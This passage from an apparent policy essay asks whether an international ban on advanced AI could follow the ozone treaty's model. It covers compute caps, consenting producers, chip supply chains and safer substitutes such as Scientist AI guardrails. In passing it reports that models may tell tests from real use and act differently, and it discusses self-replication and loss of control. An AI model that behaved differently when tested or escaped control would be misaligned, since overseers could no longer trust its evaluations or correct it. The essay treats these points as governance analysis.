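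A bill now before the US Congress has the same difficulty. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, published the day of the launch, describes it as AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover AI able to disempower humanity. A prosecutor could argue that some current models already meet the broader wording, and a company could argue for years that its model did not meet the narrower one. The bill is unlikely to pass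 the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but an international ban would need to settle the same question.

More specific capabilities are easier to test, though not yet in a way that would support a treaty. Bello describes conflicting tests for self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself onto other machines. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai found that models from Meta and Alibaba could do this. The Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none could. Both teams may have tested competently, because results depend on the tools a model gets and on how hard the testers push it. AI testers have no agreed procedure to repeat until one team finds its mistake, as two laboratories could if they disagreed about whether a cylinder held CFC-11.

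The tests also tend to miss capabilities. OpenAI calls its results "a lower bound", since testers find only what they know how to look for and manage to draw out. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bello cites, says it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so a model could behave differently during a test. The most capable systems can also exceed what a test can reliably measure. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert about 17 hours, but warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

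Those who set a capability threshold can also change it. Anthropic promised stronger precautions for any model that could "significantly help" certain groups to make and use chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026 it acknowledged that a new model met this threshold "under a very literal reading", but it believed the model did not pose the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture, and in May it changed the wording. Anthropic may have been right about the risk, but the episode shows that such wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation. A state under pressure to keep up with a rival would have more reason than Anthropic to use that room.

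Capability rules have another weakness as a way to prevent dangerous systems from being built, because no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A rule that depends on test results can be applied only once the model exists, and by then someone may have stolen or copied the weights.

### What people use it for

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates by use, with stricter rules for purposes such as sorting job applications or scoring credit. This approach is clear enough when a company sells a product for a stated purpose. A ban on using AI for a certain purpose also keeps the same meaning as algorithms become more efficient. Casar says the American bill would prohibit the use of AI to design nuclear and biological weapons, and such a restriction can closely match the danger when the danger comes from a person's intentions.

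A use-based rule doesn't fit a general limit, though. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, since its users decide what to ask of it. And the two draft treaties mainly address the risk that a very capable system acts against the wishes of the people who built it. That risk involves no intended use to prohibit, so a rule would have to prohibit building the system.

### How fast a fixed cap erodes

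That leaves compute as the most workable basis for a general limit, either alone or together with chips. Its great weakness is durability, since better algorithms and data keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a run of a given size does the work of one that is gᵗ times larger after t years. The time it takes for a run at the cap to match a run k times larger under the old methods is

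t = log k ÷ log g

The usual estimate of g is about 3. Scher and colleagues take it from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues on progress in language models. For k = 10, the formula gives log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1 years. The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a run at the cap to match one 10 times larger | Equivalent size of a run at the cap after 5 years |
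|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 32 times the cap |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 243 times the cap |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 7,776 times the cap |

The true rate is uncertain, and an average hides sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Treaty members would have time to react to a steady rate, but another jump of that size might give them very little warning. The figure of 3 also leaves out some gains that come after training. Since OpenAI's o1 model of 2024, developers have improved results by letting models work for longer on each question, which a cap on training would not limit.

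Finke concludes that a compute limit would not pause AI development even if states set it below the size of training run that developers commonly use. Among the models just above the proposed cap, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. If training efficiency triples each year, developers could match DeepSeek-R1 within the cap about 15 months after it was built, and gpt-oss-120B after about 18 months.

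The chip limit weakens in the same way. To keep the same limit on what unmonitored owners could train, states would have to cut the threshold from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year, fewer than 2 after two years, and less than a single chip after three. Scher and colleagues accept this, and say that without some check on algorithms, any monitoring system short of a draconian one could last only a few years before ordinary consumer computers became dangerous.

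### Lowering the cap

States could lower the cap, as the ozone parties tightened their limits, and give the task to a technical body. Both drafts provide for this. Miotti calls his thresholds "imperfect proxies" and has the parties review them at least once a year. He gives an international agency the power to adjust them, but the parties would only promise to negotiate its creation, so for an unknown period nobody would clearly hold that power.

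Scher and colleagues propose a more complete procedure. The head of their technical body could lower a threshold at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change would last thirty days. Keeping it longer would require approval from an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China, either of which could veto it.

This procedure is fast enough. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a thirty-day wait adds only about 9 percent to what a run at the cap can achieve. Even the six months that the ozone treaty allows before a tightening vote takes effect would add about 73 percent, which is tolerable if the cap has some margin. The veto is more worrying. The ozone treaty binds parties that lose a tightening vote, but under this draft a country whose companies were about to benefit from better algorithms could keep the old cap by refusing to agree. Scher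 and colleagues have a reason for the veto, since neither power would be likely to join an agreement that the other could tighten against its will. But the veto makes the comparison with the ozone treaty much weaker.

When the ozone parties tightened a limit, they got more protection than before. Scientists may refine their estimate of a chemical's ozone-depleting potential, but a tonne of CFC-11 does not become more destructive each year. By contrast, the same amount of computing can produce a more capable AI each year, so states would have to lower their cap by two-thirds annually just to keep the protection they started with. After about 4.2 years, the cap would have fallen from 10²⁴ to 10²² operations, the level below which the draft now requires no approval. Each reduction would also apply to more people, from a handful of large companies at first to anyone who could run half a million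 dollars' worth of chips for a week.

Scher and colleagues therefore propose to slow algorithmic progress as well, by banning research that advances frontier AI. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations could use only techniques on an approved list. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they point to existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research. If the ban worked, the cap would stay effective for much longer. But the controlled item would include ideas, which are far harder to list than chips. Their definition of the relevant methods covers model designs, training algorithms and ways of preparing data, but not prompting, which is how a user words instructions to a finished model. Miotti's draft lists new prompting techniques among the developments that would make a fixed cap too generous. A new approach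 to AI that needed little compute would be a bigger problem, and Scher and colleagues expect it would make the agreement much harder to enforce.

The members would also need a way to raise the cap, since the ban in both drafts is meant to last only until people can build such systems safely. The ozone parties did not have this problem because hardly anyone wanted CFCs back. Finke suggests giving a new organisation five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limit, after which the parties could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. He argues that a limit based directly on the danger might not need such conditions, but nobody yet knows how to write one that developers could not get around.

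On this evidence, states could define the controlled item precisely enough for a short agreement. They could write a compute cap that officials would know how to apply, and if progress continued at its historical rate, the cap would keep much of its effect for a year or two. The condition is not met for a halt that might last decades, which is what Scher and colleagues have in mind. Meeting it would require either a research ban that nobody has tried on this scale or a long series of reductions in the cap that both leading powers would have to approve.

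### A definition without a threshold

A definition can also fail because a government changes what a word means. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (full text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). Under Section 3, the new term covers everything already defined as artificial intelligence in American law. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarizes the existing definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans, which includes a spam filter.

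Researchers had used "superintelligence" for a threshold that current systems had not reached, but the order applies the term to every AI system. Bello objects that the term therefore no longer marks a threshold, and that the new usage leaves no word for the point at which more capable systems should get closer checks. On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies also signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Despite the order's broad definition, the accord's commitments concern frontier models, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

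The order has had little legal effect so far. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes that it changes no statute and places no duty on private companies. The order also gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress could adopt. That definition might restore a threshold. But the order calls for a definition that reflects the capabilities it attributes to "today's frontier systems", so the threshold could easily end up at a level that existing models have already passed.

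The change has nevertheless begun to affect international language. Bello reports that Washington has been pressing its partners to adopt the term, and that in October the steering committee of the International Monetary Fund issued a chair's statement that referred to "advanced intelligence technologies" and did not mention AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), Trump said in November that the American financial regulator would soon make the term mandatory. A binding rule could, however, face a free-speech challenge.

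If a treaty bans "superintelligence" without defining it, one party could read the ban as covering nearly all software that makes predictions and another as covering nothing that yet exists. A treaty can guard against this by defining its terms, as both drafts do. If a government had renamed CFC-11 in 1987, its customs officers would still have had to count the same number of tonnes. A compute cap has the same advantage, because if training a model took 10²⁴ operations, calling the model something else does not change that number.

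## Counting the producers whose consent is needed

A compute cap affects only those who could otherwise train a model above it. If there are few of them, a handful of governments could agree on the cap among themselves, as was nearly the case in the ozone negotiations.

### The CFC industry around 1986

A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. Soon after the Montreal Protocol was signed, producers from around the world set up two joint programmes to test possible replacements. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, counts thirteen CFC producers among the founders and seventeen members by the mid-1990s. These figures probably leave out state-run plants in the Soviet Union and China, so the total number of producers was somewhat higher.

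The American company DuPont was the largest producer. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) put its share in the mid-1970s at more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Estimates for the mid-1980s usually give the European Community about 45 percent of world production and the United States about 30 percent. American manufacturers had lost an estimated 20 percent of the global market because of the early ban on spray cans.

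With so few producers, one company could change the course of the talks. Falkner says DuPont single-handedly destroyed the industry's united front when it came out in support of an international limit in 1986. Small numbers also made the industry easier to monitor. Companies reported their output through a trade association, using a system DuPont had helped develop, and DuPont's scientists could use those figures to track the recovery in sales after the spray-can bans. Having few factories also greatly reduces the work of a fund that pays to convert them.

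The companies that used CFCs, by contrast, ranged from small refrigerator repair businesses to large electronics manufacturers, and Falkner thinks they were too diverse to coordinate. The treaty avoided much of this problem by limiting what states produced and imported, so nobody had to get the consent of every company that used CFCs.

Having few producers also had drawbacks. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations, and a company that dominates an industry at home can have a lot of influence over its government. The FTC, the American competition regulator, warned in 1988 that producers holding many CFC permits might restrict output and raise prices. An agreement among a few AI companies to slow down would raise the same concern.

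### AI at each layer

There is no official list of frontier developers. *AI race needs a brake pedal*, a September 2026 opinion piece in The Korea Times by Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of a forum for AI diplomacy, refers to twelve leading AI companies. Counting by country gives a similar total of eleven. The United States has five, which are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the model-building divisions of Google and Meta. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, refers to six leading Chinese companies. Those six together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so some of them may struggle to stay near the frontier.

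In 2024, the commenter in Dlal's thread could still assume that every frontier laboratory was in one country. That assumption is no longer safe, but Poleg finds in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that, as of August 2026, the United States and China still account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch's database of notable models.

The hardware these developers need comes from an even smaller group. Nvidia and a few other American companies design most AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the processors using machines from ASML. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet equipment that prints the finest circuits. Three companies make high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor working, and TSMC then joins the memory and processor in one package. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026)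 tracks these parts. Most of the finished chips go to five American companies, and all but Meta rent out part of their capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their computing power by renting it from these companies.

The shares below come from Epoch, the market research company Counterpoint Research and the technology site SamMobile (2026).

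| Layer | Main producers or owners | Share | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, then Google and Amazon | Nvidia: over 60% of AI computing power | Epoch AI, running count |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC | 73% of contract chipmaking of all kinds | Counterpoint Research, first quarter of 2026 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML | 100% | Sole maker |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33% and 18% | SamMobile, second quarter of 2026 |
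| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% of AI computing power | Epoch AI, fourth quarter of 2025 |

At its narrowest points, this supply chain is more concentrated than the CFC industry ever was. It is also more concentrated than model development, where about a dozen companies compete and none has a position like ASML's. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, explain part of the difference. AI needs algorithms, data and compute, but only compute depends on factories, while people can copy, share or steal the other two fairly easily.

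A limit would work better at some layers than at others. The four leading American chip designers used only about 11 percent of the world's most advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, so a limit on those wafers would also restrict phones and personal computers. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging go almost entirely into AI. Counting them would partly avoid the difficulty Scher and colleagues had in separating AI chips from other chips. It would also need the cooperation of very few governments, chiefly those of South Korea, Taiwan and the United States.

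### The two-thirds test

The Montreal Protocol's threshold for taking effect offers a test. UNEP's *Article 16* required eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. Neither the United States nor the European Community could have met the consumption requirement alone.

For AI, the United States could. Miailhe puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent, compared with 15 percent for China and 5 percent for the European Union. He gives no source, but the same split appears in MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a February bank newsletter that credits Epoch AI and the US Federal Reserve and labels the data "2025-26 estimates". A Federal Reserve (2026) note from the same month also relies on Epoch. The figures appear to come from Epoch's dataset of large chip clusters, in which the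 United States had about three-quarters of total performance and China had 15 percent as of May 2025.

The figure was more than a year old when Miailhe used it. It describes where clusters are located, not who owns or uses them, and the Federal Reserve treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because so little is public. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also reports that almost three-quarters of advanced clusters were in the United States, but it dates the figure to May 2025.

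Newer estimates measure slightly different things:

| What the estimate measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Location of large clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Ownership, end of 2025 | Over 70% for the five largest companies alone | Just over 5% |
| Where chips sold since 2022 ended up, October 2026 | 72% | About 10% |

The last row is closest to the ozone treaty's measure of consumption, since Epoch's October estimate also combines customs records with domestic production. The United States alone passes the two-thirds mark by any of these measures. Satisfying the whole article would take ten more ratifications, which could come from states with no AI industry.

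An AI treaty could therefore meet the ozone treaty's rule without China, but it would probably fail. CFC damage rose with the amount released, so if a country with 15 percent of consumption stayed out, the others could still prevent most of the harm until that country expanded its production. But if one uncontrollable AI system could endanger everyone, a country with a small share of the world's chips may be able to cause all of the harm.

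Epoch estimates that Google owned computing power equal to about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. That implies a total of about 20 million, of which Chinese companies owned a little over 1 million. Suppose a state used 100,000 of these, half a percent of the total, for one training run. If they averaged 40 percent of full speed, they would perform

100,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

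At that rate the run would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. That total is a hundred times the cap in both Miotti's draft treaty and the one by Scher and colleagues. The best models of late 2026 may have taken more operations to train, but a state with a million chips could commit more of them or extend the run.

China's smaller share would still slow it down. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. A training run that took a month at Colossus 2 would take more than 14 months at Horinger. But if American developers stopped and training efficiency kept tripling each year, Horinger could match today's one-month Colossus 2 run in the same time after about 2.4 years, even without more chips. On those assumptions, an agreement without China would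 gain about two years.

A better rule would require ratification by every state able to train a model above the limit, whatever its share of world computing power. But any one of those states could then keep the treaty from taking effect. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 has never taken effect because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so.

### Producers that the count leaves out

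A count of today's frontier developers also leaves out everyone who can use their work but could not repeat it. A competitor of DuPont's had to build a chemical plant, but someone who wants an open-weight model only has to download it. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That estimate is now a year old, and the lag will vary with what a model is used for. But even if the lag is closer to a year, a capability that only a few companies have today could be on private hard drives before negotiators agree on a treaty text.

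Many organisations can also afford to train existing models further. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) says that a training run of 10²³ operations costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Scher and colleagues would ban further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ operations, so their rule would have to cover many organisations beyond the dozen leading companies.

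Training a new model to a given ability is also getting cheaper. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds a year, a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $11 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, a country whose share of purchases stayed at 5 percent would, after about 3.3 years, be buying as much computing power each quarter as the whole world buys now.

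Governments back some of the new buyers. Epoch's list of planned clusters includes a 5-gigawatt public-private campus in Abu Dhabi. That is about a sixth of the world's AI data-centre capacity, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts at 29.6 gigawatts. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts in gigawatt-scale projects announced in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, though it warns that these projects may be harder to complete there than in the United States or Europe. Miailhe wants middle powers to pool their money and expertise in shared research programmes. If those programmes trained frontier models, they would add another producer whose consent an agreement would need.

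CFC production had spread in a similar way before the treaty. An industry table for 1981, in UNEP's archive, lists four companies in India and Argentina separately from the main producers. Production of HFCs, a replacement for CFCs, also spread. The American climate think tank C2ES (2015) reports that a few transnational companies first controlled the patents on making HFCs, but that other companies, including some in developing countries, later developed and patented their own processes.

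It is less clear that AI hardware will follow this path. China has made progress in ordinary chips. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that SMIC, a Chinese contract chipmaker, narrowed the gap with Samsung in the second quarter. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* shows that CXMT, another Chinese company, increased its share of the standard computer memory market from 4 to 10 percent in a year. Yet Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. That forecast would be much less convincing if CXMT learned to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory.

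TSMC may not keep its lead either. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both began selling chips made with 2-nanometre manufacturing, the newest generation, before TSMC did. These rivals are in the United States and South Korea, so the number of companies is growing faster than the number of governments that would have to agree.

Smuggling bypasses the suppliers. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the computing power there.

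Few companies produce the hardware, so it meets the condition. Whether model developers do depends on where states set the limit. A limit near the size of the largest training runs would directly affect about a dozen companies. A cap of 10²⁴ operations would involve many more organisations, because by the earlier calculation 1,000 H100s could reach it in 29 days, and far more organisations can buy or rent that many. The lower cap could still meet the condition if chip suppliers sold only to monitored sites. American export controls show that restricting sales can hold down a large country's share, and the smuggling estimates show how much can still get through. Controls on new chips would not affect open-weight models that people already have.

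### Whether the producers would agree

DuPont backed an international limit after its CFC business had struggled for years. The spray-can ban had left American plants with spare capacity, and CFC-11 and CFC-12 had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began reviewing the atmospheric models. They found that rising production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario, and senior managers accepted that output should stay at its existing level. The company also expected strict rules at home and hoped to earn more from substitutes.

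AI companies have much more to lose than CFC producers did. The Carnegie Endowment expects the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, and Epoch reported in May that all three makers of high-bandwidth memory had effectively sold out.

Even so, some people in the industry have called for a slower pace. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned because he thought the industry was disregarding the risk that AI could annihilate humanity. Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that companies and governments must act together to keep frontier AI under human control. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to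 accepting the evaluators.

Two rivals supported Amodei, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk, the founder of xAI, posted "Dario is right". But ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay one of its models.

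DuPont accepted more than this in 1986, when it supported a cap on production of its own product. The firm pledges from Anthropic and OpenAI in this exchange concern evaluators, who could report a danger but would not by themselves limit how much anyone trains. Voluntary promises may also weaken under competition. Miailhe notes that nine of the twelve leading companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but says the companies move these thresholds as the race intensifies because they fear losing their advantage. He adds that much will depend on how Chinese laboratories and the Chinese government respond to Amodei.

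Even an agreement among American developers might not limit total training. After the United States banned most CFC spray cans, production shifted to other countries. With AI, training could shift to other companies using the same chips. Anthropic rents most of its computing power from Google and Amazon, which could use the chips themselves or rent them to another developer if Anthropic trained less.

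## Testing whether a safer substitute exists

DuPont could give up CFCs because it expected to sell its customers a substitute. An AI company facing a limit on more capable models would also need a substitute to sell. The ozone negotiators agreed to limits before every substitute was ready, so a test for AI should cover both whether a substitute exists now and whether a binding rule could lead to one.

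### What chemists had in 1987

Chemists already knew roughly which molecules might replace CFCs. The best candidates were shaped like CFCs but had fewer chlorine atoms (Dugoua, 2023, *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*). CFC-12 has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. The hydrogen makes the molecule break down lower in the atmosphere, so little or no chlorine reaches the ozone layer. Inventors had been patenting such compounds since the 1930s, but producers lacked toxicity data, cheap manufacturing methods and equipment designed to run on them.

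DuPont had identified several replacements for CFCs by the late 1970s, but Maxwell and Briscoe report that all of them proved too toxic or too costly. Manufacturers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and they stopped the research around 1981 because no new regulation seemed likely. The estimates had not improved by the time of the treaty. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that experts convened by the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1987 put the production cost at three to five times that of CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe cite projected prices of five to ten times those of CFC-11 and CFC-12. Because CFCs were so much cheaper, only regulation could create a market for the substitutes.

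Customers could afford a coolant at three to five times the price of CFCs because they used so little of it. CFCs cost $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram, so if a car's air conditioner held one kilogram, the more expensive coolant would have added $2.60 to $7 to the cost of the car.

Nobody yet knew whether the new chemicals were safe. In March 1988, six months after the signing, DuPont and its American rival Allied-Signal each expected health and environmental tests to take at least five more years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont had recently found that a promising solvent for cleaning electronics was highly toxic to laboratory animals. That September, it announced that it would start commercial production of the coolant HFC-134a in 1990 (Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Taking Steps to Protect Endangered Ozone*). By January 1990, DuPont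 and the British company ICI had each spent about $100 million on substitute research, and DuPont thought the whole transition might cost it $1 billion (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

| Use | Position in 1987 | What took over |
|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | Cheaper alternatives already on sale | Other propellants, pumps, roll-ons and sticks |
| Foam food packaging | HCFC-22 in large-scale production, but without American approval for this use | HCFC-22, then hydrocarbons |
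| Cleaning electronics | No ready replacement for the CFC solvent | Water-based cleaning, and soldering that needs no cleaning |
| Refrigerators and car air conditioners | HFC-134a known, but not fully tested or on the market | HFC-134a |
| Fire protection | No proven alternative for some uses of halons | An end to test discharges, and water sprinklers in many buildings |

Many users replaced CFCs without switching to a similar chemical. AT&T announced a water-based way to clean electronics four months after the signing, and other electronics companies switched before DuPont could offer them a new solvent, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Andersen and Sherman's group estimates that about 85 percent of the uses of ozone-depleting substances went to other methods, to containment such as recycling, or to doing without, and the other 15 percent went to other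 fluorinated chemicals. The group took part in the phase-out and has reason to present it well, but the examples support its general point, because users needed clean circuit boards and did not care whether they were cleaned with CFCs.

### How much the rules contributed

Jehn says that the big producers backed the phase-out only after they had found substitutes. *Lessons from Ozone*, a blog post, says the opposite happened, and that DuPont's "technically impossible" alternatives became straightforward once regulation had made the old product unsellable. To test the question, Dugoua counted how often American patents and scientific articles mentioned 14 candidate molecules. She compared them with hazardous air pollutants, which are industrial chemicals with similar uses but no connection to ozone.

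Before 1987, few patents or articles mentioned the substitutes, and the numbers were flat. Patents then rose by about 400 percent and articles by 500 percent relative to the comparison group. A second method, which used a weighted mix of the comparison chemicals to get a closer match, gave smaller increases of 135 and 180 percent. Dugoua also checked whether producers had been hiding a breakthrough, as European companies suspected DuPont had. Companies with finished inventions would have rushed to patent them once the treaty made them valuable, but patenting climbed gradually, and the rise became statistically clear only in 1989.

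The study cannot completely isolate the treaty's effect. Within six months of the signing, scientists had tied CFCs to the Antarctic ozone hole and DuPont had announced that it would stop making them. Those events also encouraged research on substitutes but did not affect the comparison chemicals. Still, the study makes it unlikely that the substitutes were ready before the treaty. Producers had found the molecules by 1987, as Jehn says, but they did most of the work of turning them into products later.

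The prospect of regulation also brought in new inventors. Petroferm, a small Florida company whose chemist had worked mostly for the petroleum business, began developing a solvent to replace CFCs, according to The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?*. Carmakers helped by jointly announcing that they would adopt HFC-134a before it had full regulatory approval, which gave producers the confidence to invest in plants early.

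### Substitutes that caused new harm

HCFCs contain chlorine, so they still damage ozone, though much less than CFCs do. HCFC-123 has less than 2 percent of the ozone-depleting potential of CFC-12. DuPont planned to meet as much as 40 percent of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, and warned Congress that even the possibility of regulating them would discourage investment. Congress limited them anyway in 1990. The parties to the Montreal Protocol added HCFCs to the treaty in 1992 and sped up their phase-out in 2007.

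HFCs, one of the main substitutes adopted under the Montreal Protocol, contain no chlorine, but they trap heat. Without controls, they could have warmed the planet by up to 0.5°C by the end of the century, according to Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, and the 2016 Kigali Amendment should avoid 0.2 to 0.4°C of that warming. Countries agreed to the amendment 29 years after the original treaty.

Ozone damage builds up with each tonne emitted, so a coolant that does 98 percent less harm is almost as good as a harmless one. A 98 percent reduction might not be enough for an AI system that could do irreversible damage in a single failure, and there might be no chance to add the substitute to the treaty later.

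### A test with four parts

The ozone record suggests that a substitute can support an agreement if it meets four requirements:

- It does most of the job. It need not match the original, and UNEP noted that the replacements for CFC-11 and CFC-12 had some unfavourable properties as coolants.
- Users can bear the cost, as drivers could bear a few dollars on the price of a car.
- It lacks the original danger and does not bring a new one of similar size.
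- Firms that would otherwise resist the agreement can make it and profit from it.

The last requirement matters even when a replacement is easy to find. American farmers gained nothing from the alternatives to methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting pesticide, so they lobbied to keep it and won exemptions that delayed the ban wherever it would cause "significant market disruption". Jehn reports that research had already shown the pesticide was fairly easy to replace.

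Some users and some governments want AI models that can do dangerous things, such as break into computers. This problem hardly arose with ozone, because nobody bought a refrigerator in order to destroy ozone. A substitute may also remove the danger of misuse, where a person directs an AI system to do harm, but not the danger of loss of control, where the system acts against the wishes of the people who built it, or the reverse.

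### Narrow systems

A narrow system does one kind of task. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Determining a shape in the laboratory could take months. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold cannot write a program or plan a project, so few people worry that it will escape human control.

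Narrow systems can do excellent work where the task is well defined and there are plenty of examples to learn from, but they cover much less of what people pay general models to do. An office worker may ask one assistant to summarise a contract, fix a spreadsheet and draft an awkward letter. Replacing that assistant with narrow systems would take a separate tool for each task, and there would be no tool for tasks that nobody foresaw.

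Narrow systems can also be dangerous. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) reports that when Urbina and colleagues changed a drug-design model to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, the model proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX. A treaty allowing only narrow AI would protect mainly against loss of control, because a state could comply and still build a narrow system for hacking.

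### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has proposed an AI that would have general knowledge but no agency, meaning it would not pursue goals through action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) calls this design "Scientist AI". One part would generate possible explanations of the available data, and another would weigh those explanations to answer questions with a probability. People would decide what to do with the answer.

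Designers would have to stop such a system from developing goals by accident. One method is to fix its training objective independently of anything that happens when people use it. Another is to ask it only counterfactual questions about what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. A forecast can change what it predicts, as when predicting a bank run causes one, but training on these questions cannot reward an answer for its influence on events.

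Scientist AI could help human researchers and act as a guardrail for ordinary AI agents. When an agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the system would block it if the estimate exceeded a limit set by people. The limit would have to be very strict, because agents taking ten million actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, would cause about ten harmful events a day. The estimates would also have to be right even for unfamiliar actions proposed by a system more capable than its human supervisors.

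If Scientist AI were used as a guardrail, the dangerous agents would still be running, so it would be less like a new coolant than like the machines garages bought to recover and recycle CFCs from cars. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using it to help build superintelligent AI more safely. A treaty that banned superintelligence would have to forbid that use, even if it accepted Scientist AI as the safer substitute.

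The 2025 paper is a research plan and does not report a working system that competes with the best models. Even if one existed, its safety would depend on who held it. Someone could ask which action would best achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Automating that loop turns a system that answers questions into an agent. A company that sells agents would give up a valuable product by switching to the substitute, and a state that wanted autonomous cyberweapons would refuse it. A state that wanted help with weapons research might accept it, since accurate scientific predictions are useful for that too.

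### Models that never learned the dangerous material

Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a general model by removing it from the training text. The best public experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. Their filter used a list of technical terms to flag documents that might help someone make a biological weapon, then a small language model to decide which of those to remove. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text, some with the filter and some without.

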